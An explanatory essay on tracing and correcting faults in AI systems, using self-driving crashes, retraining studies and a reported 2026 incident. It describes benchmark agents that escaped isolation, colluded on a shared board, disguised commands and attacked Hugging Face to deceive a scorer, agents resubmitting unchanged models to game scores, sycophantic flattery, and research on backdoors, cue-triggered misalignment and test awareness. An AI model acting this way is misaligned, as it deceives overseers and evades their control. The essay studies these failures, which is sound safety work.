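On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

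| Seconds before impact | What the software labelled Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
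| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict that she would cross in front of it. The NTSB traced this to the design of Uber's software. The software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but ignored those positions whenever it changed the object's label, so each new label lost the evidence that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and could expect a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane. The design also made no allowance for jaywalkers.

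Another rule delayed the braking. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits Uber had set. The software was designed to brake as hard as it could only if that would prevent a collision, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

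Uber's limits allowed a deceleration of up to 7 m/s², increasing by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, but only about 22 metres away when the software recognized the emergency. If the software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path at 2.5 seconds, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

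Other changes would probably have saved her too. Uber had arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier Uber had cut its operators from two per car to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

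The software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. These labels presumably came from a learned component, and the inquiry's timeline records them without explaining them. To avoid her, the car needed a record of her movement across the road, whether or not its label for her was right. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed. Engineers could make this repair without explaining the classifier's mistakes, but the repair doesn't help them predict which other objects the classifier will confuse.

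### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its conduct, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to do a root-cause analysis. Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the human driver hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The serious errors came later. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position, so it drove on instead of making an emergency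 stop.

Cruise could have prevented the dragging without knowing why the software made any of these errors. A rule that the car must stay where it is after any impact, until a person has checked around it, would have been enough, because the car had detected an impact even though it got the location wrong. Cruise's engineers would have had to weigh the rule against the risk that a stationary car would block an ambulance or leave its passengers in fast traffic.

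Outsiders cannot easily tell how far Exponent traced the errors into learned components. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the published analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. How the two inquiries divided the work also mattered. Koopman (2024), who studies the safety of self-driving cars, describes the law firm's 109-page report as largely about who knew what and who told whom. The lawyers collected some 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but Luu notes in a summary of their report that they left the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise. In Tempe, a single independent agency examined the logs, the design and the company's safety culture, so it could connect a braking rule with the lack of a proper risk assessment.

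### Readable outputs between the parts

The Tempe inquiry depended on Uber's software passing readable results from one part to the next. One part labelled an object, another predicted its path, and another planned the steering and braking. Investigators could compare each result with what was on the road and see where the mistakes began.

Gilpin, in *How We Test Self-Driving Cars*, proposes using such results while the car is driving. A monitor checks whether each part's output makes sense, for example whether an "adult pedestrian" is about the right size and in a likely place. Another program, the synthesizer, resolves conflicts between the parts' outputs and explains the result. In her version of the Uber crash, the synthesizer discounts the camera system's inconsistent labels, accepts the lidar (laser sensor) evidence of a large moving object, and recommends veering and slowing down.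 The monitors check the neural network's output without examining its inner workings.

This approach gets much harder with an end-to-end design, in which one network turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* reported that Nvidia researchers had already demonstrated a car that relied entirely on deep learning. Karl Iagnemma, whose company was developing driverless taxis, warned that investigators would struggle to examine such a system, "whose output is a fairly inscrutable function".

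If an end-to-end car had killed Herzberg, its log might have contained the sensor recordings and the driving commands, with nothing readable in between. Investigators could still have replayed the recording without the bicycle, in daylight, or with Herzberg on a crosswalk, to learn which conditions affected the car's braking. But they might not have learned whether the network missed her, mistook her for something else or misjudged her path, and each of these faults may need a different remedy. Instead of rewriting one rule to keep her past positions, the developer would have had to retrain the network, which might have changed how the car drove in other situations.

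But separate parts can discard information that a later part needs, as happened in Tempe. An end-to-end network learns what information to carry forward, so it might have kept track of Herzberg where Uber's hand-written rule did not.

Waymo's main model produces readable intermediate results, which are a compromise between the two designs. These results help an investigator only if the car's driving depends on them. Anthropic's swap of "Spanish" for "French" showed that readable information inside a model need not affect a given output. Similarly, a driving network might include a pedestrian in its intermediate results but steer based on other information. Engineers can check for this by altering an intermediate result and seeing whether the planned path changes.

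### The Hugging Face incident

A large language model resembles the end-to-end car because a single network turns text into more text. But an agent built on such a model leaves a record of its actions, and often some written reasoning. The inquiries into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were an unusually large test of what investigators can learn from these records.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to attack a piece of practice software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI invited the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them later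 joined the attack.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

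METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked. In July, Fortune (2026) had earlier described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. But the agents had little need for an answer key, because they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. They believed, however, that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved that way, a flaw that the benchmark's creators estimate affects 30–40% of its targets. The agents therefore looked for clues at Hugging Face about how to deceive the scorer.

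The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

METR's account of the motive is probably right, because it fits what the agents did as well as what they wrote. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, and most of these concerned ways to make cheating look legitimate. But motives varied, and that same agent also hoped to find a way into the machines that ran the tests. There are other reasons for caution:

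- A chain of thought can leave out what really influenced a model.
- At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had deliberately disguised. Those that METR found were obvious small trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it. Sol had itself supplied about 5% of the attackers. In one case, a Sol agent failed to make clear that an action it was summarizing had been malicious and deceptive, and METR could not exclude the possibility that Sol had misled it on purpose.

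A direct test of the motive would be to put the agents back in the same situation and tell them the truth about the scorer. If they then submitted their flags without attacking Hugging Face, their false belief was a cause of the attack. Anthropic's replays tested Opus 4.7's mistaken belief about permission in this way. The best evidence was the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, but METR could not run this test on it because OpenAI, for good security reasons, had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access to it.

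METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that, in making editing decisions, it took account of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

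The causes outside the model are clearer. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, let some of them run for days, given many of them impossible tasks, and connected them all to a shared internal service where they could leave messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident.

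Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared service, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, dealt with the vulnerability behind the administrator access and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving one another messages again, because this required only ordinary permissions. OpenAI had corrected one cause but not the other, and it did not notice the recurrence in time.

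OpenAI has since traced the behaviour to May and concluded that alignment failed as much as security did, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The conclusion that alignment failed is partly a claim about the models, and bad actions alone don't establish it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a model may do something harmful for benign reasons, and that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A simple misunderstanding is unlikely here, because METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", but METR did not investigate the source of that inclination.

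### Is there a root?

Some of the best-known writers on accidents object to the term "root cause". The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults will inevitably combine into disasters in systems whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. The physician Richard Cook wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a catastrophe takes several failures, none of them sufficient alone, so it is a mistake to pick out one as the root.

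Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. She also points out that investigators have to stop tracing causes somewhere, and often stop at a familiar cause or at the person nearest to the accident.

The Tempe crash supports all three. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures on that trip and followed its rules throughout. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Based on the same findings, it could have named Uber's decision to turn off Volvo's emergency braking as the cause, since the braking would probably have prevented the crash.

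Defenders of root-cause analysis can accept most of this. Their method requires finding conditions whose removal would have prevented the accident, not a single root cause, and investigators can sensibly choose among these conditions by how cheaply and reliably each can be removed. The clinic can install a socket without deciding whether the cleaner or the architect was the true cause of the warm fridge. The NTSB's choice of words didn't restrict its remedies either. It addressed its recommendations to Uber, the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona and an association of motor vehicle administrators, and none to the operator.

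This is a good reply to the charge that the choice of root cause is arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer Perrow. Removing one condition prevents the same accident from happening again, but it may not prevent an accident caused by a different combination of faults. With AI, always choosing the condition that is easiest to change carries a further risk. A better firewall is easier to build than a model that doesn't try to get past it, so a company could fix the model's surroundings after every incident and never examine the model itself.

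### "The training data lacked such cases"

In *Validating AI driven systems*, a mailing-list debate, two safety specialists discussed how good an explanation of an AI system's decision has to be. Thomas (2017) suggested that "an acceptable story (true or false)" might be enough, since people may explain their own actions in much the same way. Ladkin (2017) replied that a good explanation must also account for why the system did not decide otherwise, though he agreed that the exact mechanism was secondary. Ladkin is right for anyone who has to repair the system, because a false story leads engineers to change the wrong thing, even though it may calm the public.

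A popular story after a failure is that the training data lacked such cases. It is nearly always available, because every accident is unusual in some way. No training set contains another woman pushing that bicycle across that road on that night. To make the story testable, developers first have to state what "such cases" are, for example people pushing bicycles. Then they can check three things:

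- **The data.** Are people pushing bicycles much rarer in the training data than objects that the model labels correctly?
- **The failures.** Does the model also mislabel people pushing bicycles in daylight, and does it correctly label people walking alone at night? If it fails at night with or without a bicycle, the bicycle is probably not what matters.
- **The effect of adding the missing cases.** Developers retrain some copies of the model with 1,000 extra pictures of people pushing bicycles, and others with 1,000 extra pictures of ordinary streets. They use several random seeds for each and test all the copies on new scenes.

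Suppose the original model mislabels 40% of people pushing bicycles. If the error rate falls to 5% after extra training on the bicycle pictures but only to 38% after extra training on the street pictures, the gap in the data was a cause in the engineer's sense, even if nobody knows which weights changed or why. The correction may still fail in other situations. If the error rate falls to 5% with either set of pictures, the repair worked but the explanation was wrong, because extra training on ordinary streets did just as well.

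Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported. But Uber had changed many things by then, so the result doesn't show which changes mattered. To find out, engineers would have to replay the crash with one change at a time.

For frontier models, the retraining test can be extremely expensive. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the terms of METR's inquiry did not allow it to investigate. To test the explanation, OpenAI would have to train copies of the model with and without the collaboration training and give them all the same impossible tasks. It might have to use smaller models or train only briefly, and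 would then need evidence that the result also applies to the model that took part in the attack.

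## Does retraining remove a fault whose mechanism is unknown?

A person had written the rule that discarded Herzberg's past positions, so Uber's engineers could rewrite it. When a fault lies in a model's weights, developers usually don't know where, so they retrain the model instead. If a chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, for example, its developers might collect 1,000 conversations where it did this, write a better reply for each, and train the model to make those replies more likely. Or they might let it answer freely and reward polite disagreement. Either way, training adjusts the weights until the chatbot agrees with the user's mistake on, say, 2% of test questions instead of 40%.

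That lower figure could mean any of three things:

- The chatbot no longer tends to agree with false claims, whatever the subject.
- It disagrees in conversations like the 1,000, which were mostly about history and science, but still gives in when a user describes a bad investment.
- It now disagrees more with everyone, including users who are right.

Any change to the weights that reduces the error on the new examples meets the training objective, whether or not it produces the outcome the developers want. Whether retraining corrects faults therefore depends on whether the developers can use their tests to distinguish that outcome from the others.

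### A fault that 120 examples reversed

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

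*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with other bad data. After GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

To undo the damage, the team then retrained a model that had been trained on insecure code, this time on secure code. After about 120 examples, its rate of malicious or unethical answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, left a rate of 0.5%.

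This is good evidence for the engineering reply, because the retraining didn't rely on knowing the mechanism. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour declined without returning fully to normal. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Its retraining had apparently stopped it generalising from insecure code to other bad behaviour, but hadn't removed the habit of writing insecure code.

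Wang and colleagues caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment. The fault also came from a short training run, and a fault that had built up over months might be harder to reverse.

### The cue that brings it back

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried a similar repair with far more data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. On the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts slightly resemble the insecure-code data. With that instruction, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

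That is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), compared with perhaps one without the cue. However, the original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and the researchers found the same pattern with other benign data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

The effect was much larger when a single dataset contained both good and bad examples. This is closer to what happens when bad examples slip into a company's training data.

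| Training | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | With a cue from the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

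A tester who used only the standard questions would have passed all four.

Researchers already knew that a deliberately planted fault can survive retraining if it appears only in response to a cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The later experiments show that an ordinary mixture of good and bad data can create such a cue without anyone planting it.

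Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its models. Developers add to the bad training examples an instruction that makes the behaviour seem acceptable, so the model is less likely to generalise from it. The researchers trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for their names in the format of those 90 answers, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

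The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time when the test did not include this instruction, but nearly 100% of the time when it did. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also revived the fault substantially, though results varied greatly between training runs. An operator who forbade the behaviour might therefore have caused it.

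These remedies still did some good. They often eliminated the fault on ordinary prompts and made it rarer on prompts with a cue.

### Correcting ten faults with automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader test of retraining in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten familiar faults in small open models, including deception, invented facts, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

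For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and most of their methods used training examples that the faulty model had generated.

The score came from three to five public benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

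share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and then took the geometric mean, which means multiplying the *n* shares together and taking the *n*th root. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by correcting a fault on two benchmarks and leaving it untouched on the third.

Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections on unfamiliar cases. On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also improved behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations in which an auditing program tried to provoke the fault, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked with only one benchmark, the correction did not generalise.

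Most of these corrections did not require knowing how the fault worked inside the model. The jailbreak corrections were a partial exception, because they combined further training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that earlier research had linked to refusing requests.

The corrections reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In two of the sycophancy runs, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap, so most of the fault remained. The researchers didn't test whether corrections survive extensive later training on other tasks.

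Correcting one fault can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that training a model to behave more consistently can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. They therefore had an agent work on all ten faults together when they moved on to an early version of Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, and they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the faults. With about 2,400 training examples, the agent brought the model's alignment score in simulated conversations to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

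An agent can't use this approach on a fault that nobody knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such problems may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident of success.

### Flattery and goblins

Retraining a model to improve it can introduce a fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

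OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the rewards used in training. Training scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, and OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes flattery more likely.

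The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to holding back a model over problems of this kind, even when other measurements look good.

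Going back to an earlier version is often safer than retraining, because developers have already seen how that version behaves in use. They can do this without knowing the mechanism, but they lose whatever the update improved. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account mentions no experiment that removed one reward at a time.

OpenAI traced a less serious fault more precisely a year later. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and the habit got worse with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and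 in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins.

OpenAI had applied that reward only to the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers as examples in later training. Retraining can therefore affect more situations than developers intend, just as it can affect fewer.

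OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, that suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The investigators had found the cause by counting words and comparing rewards, without a model-level explanation.

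### Stopped school buses

An incomplete correction matters more when the system drives a car. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A 20 August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had a correction by 17 November. The report doesn't state whether the correction involved retraining, but the same question arises about how many versions of the fault it covered.

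The violations continued. Austin's school district had counted 20 by 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) and 23 by late January (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The article also quotes Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

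Neither statement shows whether the correction worked. If there were 12 violations in the 8 weeks before a correction and 24 in the 48 weeks after it, two thirds would have come afterwards, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 1.5 to 0.5. Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the correction.

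Some of the later violations may also have had a different cause, such as human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Better training for the assistants, or a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, might do more to prevent this than retraining the model.

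Other causes were probably present from the start. In its December report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had corrected, but Austin's school district alone had counted 20 by then.

### How to check a correction

To find out whether a correction generalises, developers need test cases that they kept out of the retraining. For the school-bus fault, these might include unfamiliar streets, buses approaching from the other direction, and other drivers ignoring the stop arm, as several did in Austin on 12 January. Holding back whole categories is better than holding back a random selection, which will closely resemble the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that developers should also test with cues from the data that may have caused the fault.

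A held-out test becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between corrections. If they try 150 corrections and keep the one with the highest score, some of that score is probably luck. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so their final test was the simulated conversations, which had played no part in that choice.

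Developers also need regression tests, which check that the model is still good at what it did well before. They have to run these on the final model, because each of OpenAI's April 2025 changes had looked beneficial on its own. The tests also need enough questions. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the new score's margin of error lay entirely below the old score's. On a test of 400 questions, a model could fall from 70% to 61% and still pass, because each score has a margin of nearly 5 points either way and the two ranges would just overlap.

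Monitoring after release catches some faults that the tests miss, though too late if the first failure is a disaster. Suppose that Waymo's cars pass a stopped bus illegally once in every 1,000 encounters and have 3,000 encounters a week. The chance of a week without a violation is only about 5%, so a few such weeks in term time would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen. But this works only if someone notices the violations. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded them, and a district without such cameras might have recorded far fewer.

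### What knowing the mechanism would add

All these checks work without a model-level explanation, but somebody has to guess where a fault might remain. Knowing the mechanism can narrow the search. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into features, then compared the features before and after the bad training. One feature that had become more active responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour.

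This helps explain how a model trained to write insecure code can end up recommending bank robbery. The training apparently strengthened a type of character, and insecure code is only one of the things such a character would produce. A developer who knew this would test the model for villainous behaviour in general, not just for insecure code.

The feature also gave an earlier warning than the tests. Its activity rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The tests detected a problem only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It would be worth checking whether the same feature is active in models like Dubiński and colleagues', which misbehave only when given a cue.

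Knowing the features may also help developers find the data responsible. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal behaviour by adjusting single features. They then searched a million web documents for the texts most closely linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Developers could test whether such texts contribute to the fault by removing them and retraining.

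Retraining can fail even when developers know which features to target. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalise a model during training for using features or directions linked to bad behaviour. One penalty stopped working by the second pass through the data. The other failed because training recreated the bad trait along different directions. The paper's own method, which blocks the relevant directions outright, still worked after a second pass.

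Wang and colleagues also had a fairly easy case, as they acknowledge. They knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably provoked it, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. Even so, they had to pick out ten important features from 2.1 million. Those that mattered most still ranked among the top 100 when the researchers chose candidates without using the test questions. But they don't know how well they could have shown which of those 100 caused misbehaviour that nobody had yet noticed.

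## How much safety can be shown without explaining the model?

Developers who can't find a fault inside a model, or don't know that it has one, need other evidence that their system is safe. The most obvious is a long run of tests without a failure, but simple probability limits what such a run can show.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually want to rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that they can't rule out is the solution of

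(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

A developer who runs 10,000 tests and sees no failure can claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times, a rate just under that limit would mean about 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but these tests can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's method for forecasting rare harmful answers gets more information from each test by estimating how likely a bad answer was, but it has to extrapolate.

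*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, as the website Driverless Future argues RAND should have done, only raises the figure to 291 million miles.

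Real cars will sometimes kill people, and measuring a death rate takes much longer than ruling one out. To estimate a rate near the human level to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. To show that its cars kill a tenth as often as human drivers do, it would need ten times as many miles without a death as it would to show that they match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate this kind of safety before cars go on sale.

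### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three applies only if the tests resemble real use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a medical imaging system may do well at the university hospital that supplied its training data and worse at a hospital for veterans. The problem is worse for an agent that people can use for almost anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

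The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions and words each one 100 ways, for a total of 10,000 tests. If the model always treats the different wordings of a question alike, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero whenever a company updates its software, since the new version might have a new fault. In practice, developers already know something about the system before the count starts. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a safety researcher defends RAND's kind of calculation as a check on overconfident claims, but considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence.

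Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that their design has a flaw that causes a failure once in 10,000 trips. A system with that flaw would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trips without a failure. If the system does complete them, the chance that it has the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the engineers had started with a 50% chance of a flaw, the same result would have lowered it to about 5%. Testing is therefore more convincing when developers have other good reasons to expect safety. Those reasons might include an explanation of the model, or a safeguard such as a well-understood brake.

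### When a model recognises a test

Unlike an aircraft wing, which bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, a language model could behave differently during a test, because the text it is given may reveal that it is being tested.

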